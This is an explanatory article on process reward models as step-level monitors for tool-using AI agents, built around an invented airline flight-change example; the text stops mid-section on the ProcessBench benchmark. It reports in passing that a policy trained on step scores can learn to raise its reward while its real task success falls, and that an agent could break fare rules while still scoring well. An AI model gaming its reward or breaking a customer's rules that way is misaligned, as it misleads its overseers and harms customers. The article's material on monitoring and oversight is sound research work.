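# Process reward models as step-level verifiers for AI agents, and how to set the threshold for intervention

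## What a process reward model does while an agent is working

A process reward model (PRM) is a model that scores each step of a language model's work, instead of only the finished result. Researchers first built PRMs to check mathematical solutions line by line, and more recently for AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to do things like search websites, edit files, query databases and change bookings. An agent's wrong tool call can do damage as soon as it runs, whereas an error in a mathematical solution does no harm until somebody relies on the answer. A low score during an agent's run can therefore be a reason to interrupt it, and the operator has to decide the score below which to do so.

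### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop. The language model reads the task and the history so far and produces an action. Software outside the model carries out the action and adds the resulting observation, such as a list of search results or an error message, to the history. The model then produces its next action from the longer history. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) defines an action as one complete response from the model, which can contain reasoning text, a tool call or the final answer. The loop may repeat many times. According to *unrolling the codex agent loop*, OpenAI's description of how its coding agent Codex works, an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn.

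The *policy* is the model that chooses the actions. A *trajectory*, or more loosely a run, is the full sequence of actions and observations. A *prefix* is a trajectory up to some step, before the outcome is known. A *step* is the unit that receives a score. In mathematics it is a line of reasoning, and for an agent it is usually one tool call with its result.

A *verifier* is any model that scores steps during a run, either a trained PRM or a general-purpose language model prompted to act as a judge. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) used both kinds in *E-valuator*, a method for turning verifier scores into decisions to stop a run. For two tool-calling agents, they asked the language model Claude Haiku 3.5 after each tool call to estimate the probability that the run so far was successful. For a model that reasons step by step, they used a ready-made PRM.

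In their set-up, the verifier sees the observation before it gives a score, so a tool call is scored only after it has run. A PRM can also score a proposed action before it runs, using only the history and the action itself. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) writes this score as Q(s, a), where s is the history and a is the candidate action. The order hardly matters for a search, but an alarm can prevent a mistaken payment or cancellation only if the score comes before the call runs.

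### Scoring outcomes and scoring steps

An *outcome reward model* scores only the finished trajectory. That score can differ from a score of the steps, because an agent can take sensible steps and still fail when a website blocks it. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore keeps two separate scores, one for how well the agent carried out the task in the circumstances and one for whether the user got what they asked for. A single combined score tends to be too lenient, crediting effort when the user got nothing, or too harsh, penalizing the agent for things outside its control.

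The comparison between process and outcome supervision began in mathematics, when Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) tested both on grade-school word problems in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. A model rewarded only for correct final answers got 23.5 per cent of answers wrong, about the same as the 22.3 per cent for a model trained to imitate human-written solutions. The models differed more in their reasoning. Among solutions with a correct final answer, human annotators found at least one faulty step in 19.8 per cent of those from the answer-trained model and 11.4 per cent of those from the imitating model, though the annotators disagreed often enough to make both figures rough. In 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues ran a similar comparison on harder problems, collected some 800,000 human labels for single steps, and found that step-level supervision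 produced clearly better problem-solving.

PRMs for tool use followed in 2025 and 2026. *GUI-Shepherd* (2025) covers agents that operate graphical interfaces, and *SCI-PRM* (2026) covers scientific reasoning with outside tools. The meaning of a PRM's score depends on the labels used to train it. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that the correctness of a single agent action is not clear-cut as it is in mathematics, so developers have to estimate it from how runs eventually turn out. Even in mathematics, the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that a label may record whether a step is correct without recording whether the model is on the right path.

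### Training, ranking and raising an alarm

Developers can use step scores as rewards when they train the policy. In reinforcement learning, the policy tries out actions, and training makes the ones that earn high rewards more likely. Scoring every step gives training much more information than a single verdict at the end. Choudhury trained a small model this way on ALFWorld, a text game of household chores such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. Over three rounds, the share of tasks it completed rose from 64.9 to 88.1 per cent. A known hazard is that the policy can learn to earn higher scores while getting worse at the task. In one experiment, after 400 training steps, success began to slide from 82 to 70 per cent while the process reward kept climbing.

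Step scores can also rank candidates. Uesato and colleagues sampled 96 solutions to each problem and used a reward model to choose among them. Choudhury ranked candidates one turn at a time. The agent sampled 16 possible actions and carried out the one with the highest score, which raised success from 88.1 to 91.0 per cent. Ranking whole solutions requires a single score for each, and *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) uses the lowest step score. Ranking whole runs suits tasks with no outside effects, unlike changing a flight, where each candidate run would alter the booking.

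A monitor must decide whether to raise an alarm from a single unfinished run, with no other run to compare it to. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) studies a very simple rule, which raises an alarm at the first step k where the score s_k falls below a threshold λ. The same λ applies at every step.

Raising an alarm while an agent is working seems to be the newest use of process reward models. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides the field into test-time scaling (ranking and search while the model answers) and reinforcement learning. It mentions pruning dead ends and improving safety among the applications to agents, but has no separate category for alarms.

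The difference matters because ranking only compares scores with one another. If every score were 0.2 lower, the best candidate would still rank first. Training methods that learn from pairs of responses also use only which one scored higher. Choudhury notes that his PRM learns to predict absolute values, although he only uses them relatively. When he trained a version on comparisons alone, the resulting agents did about equally well. Other reinforcement learning methods train on the score itself, so its size matters, but it doesn't matter whether a particular step scored 0.39 or 0.41. An alarm with a threshold of 0.4 would treat those two scores differently, so it is only useful if 0.4 means roughly the same degree of trouble at step 2 as at step 7, and in an easy task as in a hard one. This requires a stable scale, but the score doesn't have to be a true probability, which is the separate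 matter of calibration.

### A flight change in eight tool calls

In an invented example, a customer asks an airline's agent to move her Thursday flight to Friday. The agent makes eight tool calls, and a verifier scores each call before it runs.

| Step | Tool call | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up the customer | 0.82 |
| 2 | List her bookings | 0.85 |
| 3 | Read the fare rules | 0.78 |
| 4 | Search a partner airline for seats (finds none) | 0.41 |
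| 5 | Search the airline's own Friday flights | 0.74 |
| 6 | Cancel a booking (the wrong one) | 0.38 |
| 7 | Book the Friday flight | 0.30 |
| 8 | Send a confirmation | 0.22 |

With the threshold at 0.5, the alarm goes off unnecessarily at step 4, since the search is harmless and the agent is back on course one call later. At 0.4, it goes off at step 6, just before the cancellation goes through. At 0.35, it goes off at step 7, after the customer has lost a booking she wanted to keep. Only a threshold above 0.38 and no higher than 0.41 triggers the first alarm at step 6.

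The problem is that steps 4 and 6 get nearly the same low score on a single scale, for quite different reasons. *AgentProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark of tool-using runs with human labels on each step, gives a step +1 if it is correct and makes progress, 0 if it is neutral or exploratory, and −1 if it is incorrect or harmful. The fruitless search would be a 0 and the cancellation a −1.

What happens after the alarm is a separate choice. Schirmer and colleagues mention halting the output, passing it to a stronger verifier, or calling in a human reviewer. For an agent in the middle of a task the main interventions are:

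- Stop the run. If this happens before step 6 executes, the customer still has both bookings and no new flight.
- Undo the last step, or block it if it has not run yet, and let the agent try again from there.
- Warn the agent, by adding a message to its history that the proposed call looks wrong, and let it continue.
- Restart the task from the beginning, which throws away the sound steps along with the bad one.
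- Hand over to a stronger model or to a member of staff.

A needless warning at step 4 might waste a few seconds, and a needless handover a few minutes of an employee's time. At step 7 there are also fewer options in practice, because the airline may not be able to reinstate a cancelled ticket.

### False alarm rate, power and AUROC

Judging a threshold requires many runs with known outcomes. A single low score sets off the alarm, so the lowest score in each run determines whether it goes off. Suppose, again hypothetically, that the airline has nine recorded runs in which nobody intervened. Five succeeded, with lowest scores of 0.71, 0.64, 0.58, 0.45 and 0.37. Four failed, with lowest scores of 0.60, 0.48, 0.38 and 0.22 (the flight change above).

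The *false alarm rate* is the share of otherwise successful runs in which the alarm goes off at some step, or P(s_t < λ for some t | the run succeeds). *Power* is the share of failing runs in which the alarm goes off at some step.

| Threshold | First alarm in the flight change | False alarm rate | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Step 4 | 2 of 5 (40%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| 0.4 | Step 6 | 1 of 5 (20%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |
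| 0.35 | Step 7 | 0 of 5 (0%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |

Lowering the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more failures, and reducing both requires a better signal. Schirmer and colleagues compared signals on mathematical solutions from a small language model, with the target for false alarms near 30 per cent. Alarms based on a PRM caught over 90 per cent of the wrong solutions. Alarms based on the small model's own confidence in its words, which takes almost no compute to measure, caught around half.

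Both measures count runs, so the pointless alarm at step 4 of the flight change counts towards power rather than the false alarm rate, because the run ended badly. It also scores better than the well-placed alarm at step 6 on detection delay, which Schirmer and colleagues define as the average fraction of a failing run that passes before the alarm. That fraction is 4/8 for the early alarm and 6/8 for the later one. Whether the early alarm deserves this credit depends on the intervention. Stopping the run at step 4 saves the booking, but retrying the search doesn't, since the agent may well go on to cancel the wrong booking two calls later.

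*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores separate successes from failures without setting a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success ranks above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The nine runs give 5 × 4 = 20 pairs, each with one success and one failure. In 14 of them, the success's lowest score is higher than the failure's, so the AUROC is 14/20, or 0.70.

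Suppose the airline switches to a verifier whose scores are exactly half as large. Every pair keeps its order, so the AUROC is still 0.70. But the highest of the nine runs' lowest scores is now 0.355, so a threshold of 0.4 sets off the alarm in all nine runs. Halving the threshold would fix this, but the airline would need labelled runs to notice the problem.

A good AUROC does not guarantee that a usable threshold exists, either. *PrefixGuard* (2026) tests a monitor that assigns the prefixes of agent runs to a limited number of risk levels. The threshold was meant to keep false alarms to about 10 per cent of successful runs. In 25 of 48 repetitions of the experiment, with different settings and random seeds, the monitor raised no alarm on any test run. These included all 12 repetitions on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites. The levels were too coarse, because successful runs had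 reached the highest risk level so often that any threshold low enough to catch that level would have broken the 10 per cent limit.

The same monitor did much better on τ²-Bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, where one setting caught 83.7 per cent of failing runs with a false alarm rate of 8.8 per cent. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites *PrefixGuard* as evidence that strong ranking does not guarantee actionable alerts when false alarms must be rare.

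## How step scores are trained, and what each kind of label makes them mean

In the flight change, the verifier scored the wrong cancellation at 0.38. The meaning of that score depends on the labels the verifier was trained on. It could be the probability that a human reviewer would approve the call, the share of runs that still end well after it, or a language model's rating of the call on a scale from 0 to 1. A threshold of 0.4 would therefore stop the call for a different reason in each case.

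The training itself is usually much the same. The model reads the task and the run so far and produces a score r between 0 and 1, and training reduces a penalty for disagreeing with the label y. Zheng and colleagues list cross-entropy among the standard penalties:

−y log r − (1 − y) log(1 − r)

This penalty is smallest on average when r equals the average label of all the prefixes the model can't tell apart. So if a well-trained PRM scores a step at 0.38, the average label of steps like it is about 0.38, and what that score means depends on what the labels recorded.

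### Human judgements of each step

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) introduced PRM800K, a dataset of human labels for the steps in 75,000 solutions to 12,000 mathematics problems. Labellers marked each step as positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step was correct, reasonable in context and easy to check. A positive step also made progress towards the solution, and any other step was negative. The labellers knew the final answer but had no worked solution, so that they would not favour one route to the answer.

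The PRM learns the probability of each label, and its score for a step is the probability of "positive". The score therefore depends on whether neutral steps count as positive. This choice hardly affects ranking. When the PRM picked the best of 1,860 solutions to each problem, its pick was correct 78.2 per cent of the time with neutral counted as positive and 77.4 per cent with neutral counted as negative. But the choice could matter a lot for an alarm. The fruitless search at step 4 of the flight change, a typical neutral step, would score well if neutral counted as positive and about as badly as the wrong cancellation if neutral counted as negative.

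A threshold on a score trained on reviewers' labels stops steps that a reviewer would probably reject. A sound step in a nearly hopeless task still scores well, and a mistake that the agent could easily repair still scores badly.

PRM800K's labellers stopped at the first negative step in nearly all of the data. Lightman and colleagues chose this to simplify the comparison with outcome labels and keep labelling costs down, but as a result the PRM saw almost no labelled steps after a mistake. Agents often carry on after a mistake, and the PRM has little training data for scoring the steps that follow.

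The choice of solutions also affects the level of the scores. Lightman and colleagues mostly showed labellers solutions that the current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because those were the most informative. Only 14.2 per cent of the labelled solutions ended correctly, although 73.1 per cent of the labelled steps were correct. The finished PRM leaned slightly towards positive labels. When they later used it to label steps for smaller models, they counted a step as wrong if the probability of "negative" was above 20 per cent, rather than 50. They call this threshold arbitrary, but it is an example of adjusting a threshold to correct for a known bias in the scores.

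In mathematics, a proof checker can sometimes replace the human reviewer. *LeanPRM* (2026) takes its labels from Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify, and uses them to train a verifier for proofs written in ordinary prose. A threshold on the verifier's score stops steps that would probably fail the formal check. Most tool calls have no equivalent checker, though a program could check a few firm rules, such as never cancelling a booking that the customer didn't mention.

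### Counting how many continuations succeed

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced the human labels with automatic ones. They cut a solution off after a given step, had a language model finish it several times, and compared each final answer with the known one. The more of these continuations, called *rollouts*, reached the known answer, the higher the step's label.

If six of eight rollouts succeed, the step gets a *soft label* of 6/8, or 0.75. Its *hard label* is 1, because a hard label only records whether at least one rollout succeeded.

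If 6 of 8 rollouts from a prefix succeed, the soft label is 0.75, which estimates the probability of success from that prefix. Its standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 8), or about 0.15, so the true probability could easily be 0.6 or 0.9. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take 75 rollouts from the same prefix. Much of this noise averages out in training if the data contains many similar prefixes. The probability also depends on the model that generated the rollouts, and a different model might succeed more or less often from the same point.

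Hard labels put the score on a different scale. If each rollout succeeds with probability p, the hard label from eight rollouts is 1 with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁸. A perfectly trained PRM would therefore give a score of 0.83 to a prefix whose success probability is only 0.2. A threshold of 0.5 would raise an alarm only once the success probability had fallen below about 8 per cent, or about 4 per cent with 16 rollouts per label.

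Wang and colleagues trained their PRM on hard labels from eight rollouts because hard labels fit into a standard language-model training pipeline. They found no substantial difference between PRMs trained on hard and soft labels, but they tested this by choosing the best of many solutions, which only requires scores that rank the solutions correctly. A threshold also depends on the values of the scores, so the two kinds of label are not interchangeable for setting one.

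They also labelled 160 steps from grade-school word problems by hand. With four rollouts per step from a 70-billion-parameter model, the hard labels agreed with the human ones 86 per cent of the time. With more rollouts, the soft labels moved closer to the human ones, but the hard labels got worse, probably because each extra rollout is another chance to reach the right answer from a faulty step.

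The main drawback of labelling steps with rollouts is the amount of computation required. The *Math-Shepherd* data has around 440,000 solutions, with eight rollouts for every step. For an agent, a rollout is the rest of a run, including all its tool calls, so labelling one 20-step run this way could take nearly 160 partial runs. *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) calls the approach prohibitively expensive on complex tasks. It also requires an environment that can return to an earlier state. An agent that has sent an email or deleted a file can't go back and try something else, as *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out.

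### The level of the score and its change

A success probability depends on both the difficulty of the task and the quality of the agent's work. If an agent completes a hard task one time in five, the score starts at 0.2, so a threshold of 0.5 triggers an alarm before the agent has done anything.

*Rewarding Progress* (2024) proposes scoring the change instead, meaning the likelihood of a correct answer after the step minus the likelihood before it. In reinforcement learning this is the *advantage* of the step. Three invented runs show the difference:

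| Run | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task, mistake at step 3 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Easy task, mistake at step 2 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Slow decline | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.42 |

Intervening when the score is below 0.5 triggers immediately in the hard task and never in the easy one. Intervening when the score drops by more than 0.15 in one step catches the mistake in both tasks. But it misses the slow decline, where the score falls below 0.5 at step 4 although no step lowers it by more than 0.12.

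The alarm at the start of the hard task isn't necessarily false. The run will probably fail, and an operator with a stronger model available might want to hand the task to it immediately. The level of the score is a better guide than its change to whether the run will fail, but the change is more useful for judging whether the last step was a mistake.

Changes are also noisier than levels. If each of two neighbouring labels comes from eight rollouts and the true probability is about 0.75 both times, the difference between them has a standard error of about 0.22, so a drop of 0.15 could easily be chance. A sudden drop also isn't always caused by a mistake. In the flight change, the score falls by 0.37 at the harmless search and by 0.36 at the wrong cancellation, so a rule based on changes can't separate them any better than a rule based on levels.

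*Rewarding Progress* measures the change with a separate model, the *prover*, instead of the model that is solving the problem. The choice of prover matters because one that always fails or always succeeds, whatever the prefix, would show no change after any step. Searches guided by these scores were more than 8 per cent more accurate than searches guided by outcome reward models, and used computing power 1.5 to 5 times more efficiently. These results are only for search, and an alarm based on the same scores could go off unnecessarily, because a drop reflects a worse position for the prover and the agent might have coped.

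### Learning the value of actions from an agent's own runs

AgentPRM, the method that Choudhury tested on the household tasks of ALFWorld, adapts rollout labels to agents. It treats each turn as one decision, after which the environment produces an observation that the agent can't predict with certainty. A reward r usually arrives only at the end. The PRM estimates the *action value*, the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s (the history so far) and then following the current policy:

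Q(s_t, a_t) = E[r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …]

If the discount factor γ is 1 and the only reward is 1 for success, Q is the success probability. If γ is below 1, Q also depends on how long success takes. With a γ of 0.99, for example, a certain success that is still 20 turns away has a value of 0.82. A threshold on a discounted score can therefore stop a run that is slow but sound.

The training loop has three stages:

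1. The current policy plays the training games, with several runs of the same game. The method groups the runs that passed through exactly the same history and action, and uses their average return as the label for that pair.
2. The PRM learns to predict these labels, with cross-entropy as the penalty.
3. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to choose actions that the PRM scores highly, with a second penalty for moving far from the previous policy. The PRM has only seen runs by the previous policy, so its scores are less reliable further away.

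The cycle then starts again with the new policy. Stage 1 doesn't need to restart runs from the middle, so it takes much less compute than eight rollouts per step. But when Choudhury looked for states with several visits, he found that few histories repeat word for word. If only one run passed through a state and action, the label is just that run's result.

Choudhury used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for both the policy and the PRM, with 10,000 runs per round. On about 135 unseen games, the success rate reached 73.9 per cent after the first round and 85.8 per cent after the second, and the third round added little. The average number of actions fell from 14.9 to 12.7. With the same prompt, the much larger GPT-4o succeeded in 65.7 per cent of games and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 76.1 per cent.

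A second method, InversePRM, needs no success labels. It trains the PRM to distinguish the agent's actions from those in 10,000 demonstrations by an expert, a model that completes 91.0 per cent of the games. The agent completed 82.8 per cent of games after one round of training and 86.6 per cent after two. A model trained only to imitate the same demonstrations completed 63.4 per cent. Choudhury's explanation is that the imitator does poorly once it departs from the expert's path, while the InversePRM agent learns to recover by training in the environment.

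However, InversePRM's scores are hard to set a threshold for, because the training penalty depends only on Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′), the difference between the scores of neighbouring turns. When γ is 1, adding 5 to every score leaves the penalty unchanged, so training doesn't determine whether a score of 0.4 is high or low.

Scores trained on comparisons have a similar problem. The model learns which of two actions from the same state had the higher value, so adding one amount to all the scores in one state and a different amount to those in another would not affect the training. This did no harm when Choudhury trained agents on such scores, but a fixed threshold requires a common scale across steps, which these scores lack.

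When Choudhury trained on plain action values with only 10,000 runs, training was unstable, and success dropped from 64 to 32 per cent before it recovered. He then made the label half the action value and half the advantage under an older reference policy, for which he had 70,000 runs. Training became stable, and success reached 82.0 per cent. The blended score no longer estimates a success probability, so a threshold for it would have to come from labelled runs.

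### Comparing two versions of the same model

Oh and colleagues get step scores without training a PRM at all. Most current language models have been through reinforcement learning, which starts from a reference model π_ref and produces a trained model π*. Training rewards good results and usually charges a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the reference. Comparing the probabilities that the two models give to an action shows what training encouraged. The derivation takes four steps:

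1. In each state s, the ideal trained model chooses its probabilities to maximize the expected value Q(s, a), minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far its probabilities are from the reference model's. Here Q includes future penalties as well as future rewards.
2. The solution to this problem is π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) · exp(Q(s, a)/β) / Z(s), where Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1.
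3. The best value attainable in the state is V(s) = β log Z(s).
4. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives β log[π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)] = Q(s, a) − V(s).

The right-hand side is an advantage, which Oh and colleagues call the *progress advantage*. Earlier work used the same ratio to recover the reward itself, which works only if the action determines the next state. Recovering the advantage doesn't require this, because Q already averages over the observations the action might produce.

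The equation is exact only if training reached the optimum, which Oh and colleagues say is very hard to check for public models. They also rarely have the true reference model, because developers tend not to release intermediate versions, so they often use the public base model instead. To test the effect of this substitution, they trained a small model themselves on the puzzle game Sokoban and used the scores to pick one of 128 attempts at each of 64 puzzles. They picked a successful attempt every time with the true reference, but did only 4.1 percentage points better than a random pick with the base model.

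The scores did fairly well on real agent benchmarks. Oh and colleagues had two agents attempt each task eight times and used the progress advantage to choose one attempt. Averaged over four benchmarks, this raised success from 33.1 to 38.8 per cent for one agent and from 54.7 to 62.1 per cent for the other. They also used the scores to predict which customer-service runs on τ²-Bench would succeed. On the airline tasks, the scores had AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.87 across four agents, and did better than Claude Sonnet 4.6 prompted as a judge for three of them. On the retail tasks, the scores had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.72, and Claude did better for three of the four agents, with AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90. There were only 50 airline tasks, so small gaps on them mean little. They also picked the best way of combining scores for each use, which makes the results look better, although they report that one fixed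 choice still beat the other methods.

None of these tests involves a threshold. A score of zero means that the trained and reference models give the action the same probability, and it doesn't separate good actions from bad ones. A routine tool call that the reference model already got right would score close to zero, because training had nothing to change. For actions that the agent itself chooses, the average score is β times the divergence between the two models, which is never negative and varies from state to state, so zero isn't the score of an average action either.

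The scale of the scores also depends on choices unrelated to the run. A different reference model shifts the scores, and an outsider usually doesn't know β. The formula gives a score for each token (a word or piece of a word), and a tool call has many tokens. Adding the token scores makes long calls score further from zero, while averaging them or taking the highest gives other ranges. An operator would need labelled runs to set a threshold for each pair of models and each way of combining the token scores.

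### Written judgements and checklists

Some verifiers write an assessment before they give a score. Zheng and colleagues call these generative PRMs. The model first writes a critique of the step and then answers yes or no to whether the step is correct. In many versions, the score is the probability of "yes" relative to "no":

r = exp(q_yes) / (exp(q_yes) + exp(q_no))

Here q_yes and q_no are the model's raw scores for the two words. One example is ThinkPRM, which was trained on a limited number of step labels to write long chains of reasoning. The critique usually determines the answer before the model writes "yes" or "no", so these scores may cluster near 0 and 1, which would leave little room to adjust a threshold. In Oh and colleagues' airline tests, the AUROC of ThinkPRM's larger version ranged from 0.29 to 0.71. The low end is worse than guessing, though the model was trained on step-by-step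 reasoning, not customer service.

A verifier can also judge a run against a checklist, as Web-Shepherd (2025), a PRM for agents that navigate websites, does. According to Zheng and colleagues, its supervision combined human oversight with automatic checks. For the flight change, the checklist items might be finding the booking, finding a Friday flight, changing the right booking and sending a confirmation. If the score were the share of items completed, it would start at 0 and rise during a good run. A fixed threshold of 0.4 would trigger an intervention at step 1, so the threshold would have to rise as the run went on. The wrong cancellation wouldn't lower the score unless the checklist also required the customer's other bookings to stay untouched.

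The simplest way to get step scores is to ask a strong general-purpose model for them. Li and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet score actions from 0 to 1 using a written rubric, to find decisive mistakes in failed runs by an 8-billion-parameter agent. At each step, a stronger model proposed five alternative actions. A step became a candidate mistake if the agent's own action scored below 0.45 and at least one alternative scored above 0.65.

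The two thresholds only produced a shortlist of suspicious steps. For each one, Li and colleagues put the better action into the run, let the agent continue by itself, and kept the step only if the new run succeeded. This took far fewer rollouts than testing every step. Training on the confirmed steps, about 16 per cent of the total, brought the agent to 49.5 per cent on a text-only version of GAIA, a benchmark of research questions that require tools. That was a relative improvement of 37 per cent. A version trained on the judge's scores at every step, without the check, ended at least 5 percentage points lower, so the scores were useful for finding suspicious steps but too noisy to serve as labels by themselves.

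Language models seem to label some kinds of step more reliably than others. *PRO-Step* (2026), which covers models that search for documents before answering, used the language model QwQ-32B to label the steps. The researchers checked 50 runs by hand and agreed with 84 per cent of its labels. They also had a leading language model audit the labels, and measured its agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.82 for steps that give an answer, 0.52 for searches and only 0.12 for steps of pure reasoning, which were judged on whether they added anything new and useful. A threshold on scores learned from such labels may therefore work well for some steps and be close to arbitrary for others in the same run.

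*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that PRMs trained on a language model's judgements did better than PRMs trained on rollout labels. The researchers attribute this to the model that writes the rollouts, which can reach the right answer through faulty steps and so hide the mistake. They then kept only solutions where the language model and the rollouts agreed on where the error was, about 40 per cent of 860,000. A PRM trained on this smaller set was much better at finding errors in ProcessBench, a benchmark of mathematical solutions, than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as good as one trained on all the language model's labels.

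But the same three PRMs differed only marginally at picking the best of several solutions. A PRM can be good at picking solutions and much worse at locating errors, so published results on picking solutions are weak evidence that it will flag the right steps.

### The probability that a run goes wrong at this step

A PRM trained on separate labels gives each step its own score, and nothing forces the scores to add up to a sensible prediction about the whole run. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, build that connection in. Their model learns h(t), the probability that the run goes wrong at step t if it was still sound before. By "goes wrong" they mean that the correct answer is no longer reachable. The probability that the run is still sound after step t is then

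S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

If h is 0.02, 0.02, 0.30 and 0.02 over four steps, S is 0.98, 0.96, 0.67 and 0.66. After the last step, S is the predicted probability that the answer is correct.

Training uses both the outcome and the location of the first error. For a successful run, it pushes the final S towards 1. For a failed run, it pushes the final S towards 0 and raises the probability that the run went wrong at the labelled step. Zhang and colleagues tested how much the error locations help by having the model choose among 128 solutions to each of 500 competition problems. The chosen solution was correct 38.2 per cent of the time with no error locations in training, 47.6 per cent with a tenth of them, and 56.6 per cent with all of them.

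They also tested whether scores are comparable across questions, which is closer to what an alarm needs. They pooled the solutions to all questions, ranked them by score, and measured how well this ranking put correct solutions at the top, where 1 is perfect. Their model's scores were slightly more comparable than an ordinary PRM's, reaching 0.850 on one set of problems and 0.801 on another, compared with 0.845 and 0.781.

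S(t) is the probability that nothing has gone irretrievably wrong so far. It doesn't count the risks still ahead, so a hard task can start near 1 and not trigger a threshold of 0.5 before the agent has begun. For the same reason, S(t) during a run isn't the probability of success, although the paper sometimes describes it that way.

S(t) is a product of probabilities, so it can never rise. That is reasonable for a written proof, where the text contains everything needed to judge it. But an agent learns things from its environment as it works. If one search fails and the next finds the right flight, the estimated chance of success should go up, and S(t) can't reflect that.

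### Combining step scores

Developers combine step scores in several ways when they want one number for a run. Lightman and colleagues multiply them, which gives the probability that every step is correct if each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones were. Wang and colleagues take the minimum. Other options are the average and the last score. Invented runs show how differently these rules behave:

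| Run | Minimum | Product | Average | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps, all at 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 20 steps, all at 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 20 steps, the tenth at 0.20, the rest at 0.97 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

Multiplying step scores penalizes longer runs. Twenty steps at 0.97 give a product of 0.54, and a threshold of 0.5 would stop the run at the 23rd such step, even though every step looked fine. Lightman and colleagues noticed a slight bias against longer solutions, but it did little harm in ranking. Choosing the solution with the highest product gave a correct answer 78.2 per cent of the time, compared with 77.6 per cent when they ranked solutions by their lowest step score. Solutions to the same problem tend to have similar lengths, whereas an agent's runs can differ a great deal.

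Multiplying the step scores is less of a problem in Zhang and colleagues' model, because training adjusts the individual factors until their product matches the outcome. An ordinary PRM's scores aren't adjusted this way. Scoring a single step 0.97 instead of 0.99 makes no practical difference, but if all 20 steps are scored that way, the product is 0.54 instead of 0.82.

One disastrous step among twenty barely changes the average score. The minimum reflects that step's low score however long the run is, but a longer run is also more likely to include a step scored low by mistake.

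The label should determine how step scores are combined into a score for the run. If each score concerns only the correctness of its own step, the last score ignores earlier mistakes, so the minimum or the product makes more sense. A success probability already takes the whole history into account, so the latest one is the best estimate, and the minimum would penalize a run for a brief dip even after it recovered. Changes in success probability add up to the current probability minus the starting one. There is less theory on how to combine progress advantages. Oh and colleagues got good results in choosing runs when they averaged the token scores within each step and took the lowest step score, but in predicting success when they took the highest token score in each step and averaged over the steps.

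In the flight change example, multiplying the scores gives 0.54 after step 3, 0.22 after the harmless search at step 4, 0.16 after step 5 and 0.06 after the cancellation at step 6 is scored. The old threshold of 0.4 would now trigger an intervention at the search, while a threshold of 0.1 would correctly trigger one at the cancellation. Any threshold between 0.06 and 0.16 would work, a wider range than the 0.38 to 0.41 that worked with single scores. But a threshold of 0.1 would also stop a faultless run in which every step scores 0.8 at its eleventh step.

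## How well verifiers find the faulty step when agents use tools

An agent can't always undo a bad tool call, so it matters how early a verifier detects one. But agents have to experiment, because they often don't know what a file contains or which searches a website supports until they try. A failed attempt of this kind can look just like a mistake.

Scoring a call before it runs can prevent the damage, but the verifier then has to score it without the result. In the flight change example, it could flag the wrong booking in step 6 before the call ran, but it couldn't detect that the partner airline had no seats until the search at step 4 came back empty. One compromise is to score read-only calls after they run, since waiting does little harm, and to score calls that change something before they run.

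A step can also advance the task and break a rule. Suppose the customer's fare doesn't allow changes and the agent moves her to the Friday flight anyway. She gets what she asked for, so a PRM trained on whether runs succeed would score the step highly, unless the test for success also checks the fare rules. Labels therefore have to reflect whether a step is allowed as well as whether it advances the task. *AgentProcessBench* labels a policy violation −1, the same as a misread result or an invented fact. A PRM trained on these labels combines ineffective steps and forbidden ones in a single score. An airline might tolerate an occasional wasted search but no unauthorized refunds, so it would need two scores with separate thresholds.

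### The first-error test in mathematics

The first tests of whether a verifier can locate a mistake used mathematics. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 step-by-step solutions, mostly to competition problems, in which experts with doctoral-level training marked the earliest error, if any. A verifier has to identify that step or declare the solution free of errors. Later steps don't count, because it's often unclear whether a valid deduction from a wrong number is itself wrong. The benchmark includes only solutions on which three of at most five experts agreed. This rule excluded about 30 per cent of solutions, so the remaining ones are probably the clearer cases.

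The benchmark's measure, F1, combines two accuracies. If a is the share of flawed solutions in which the verifier names exactly the right step, and c is the share of flawless solutions that it passes, then

F1 = 2ac / (a + c)

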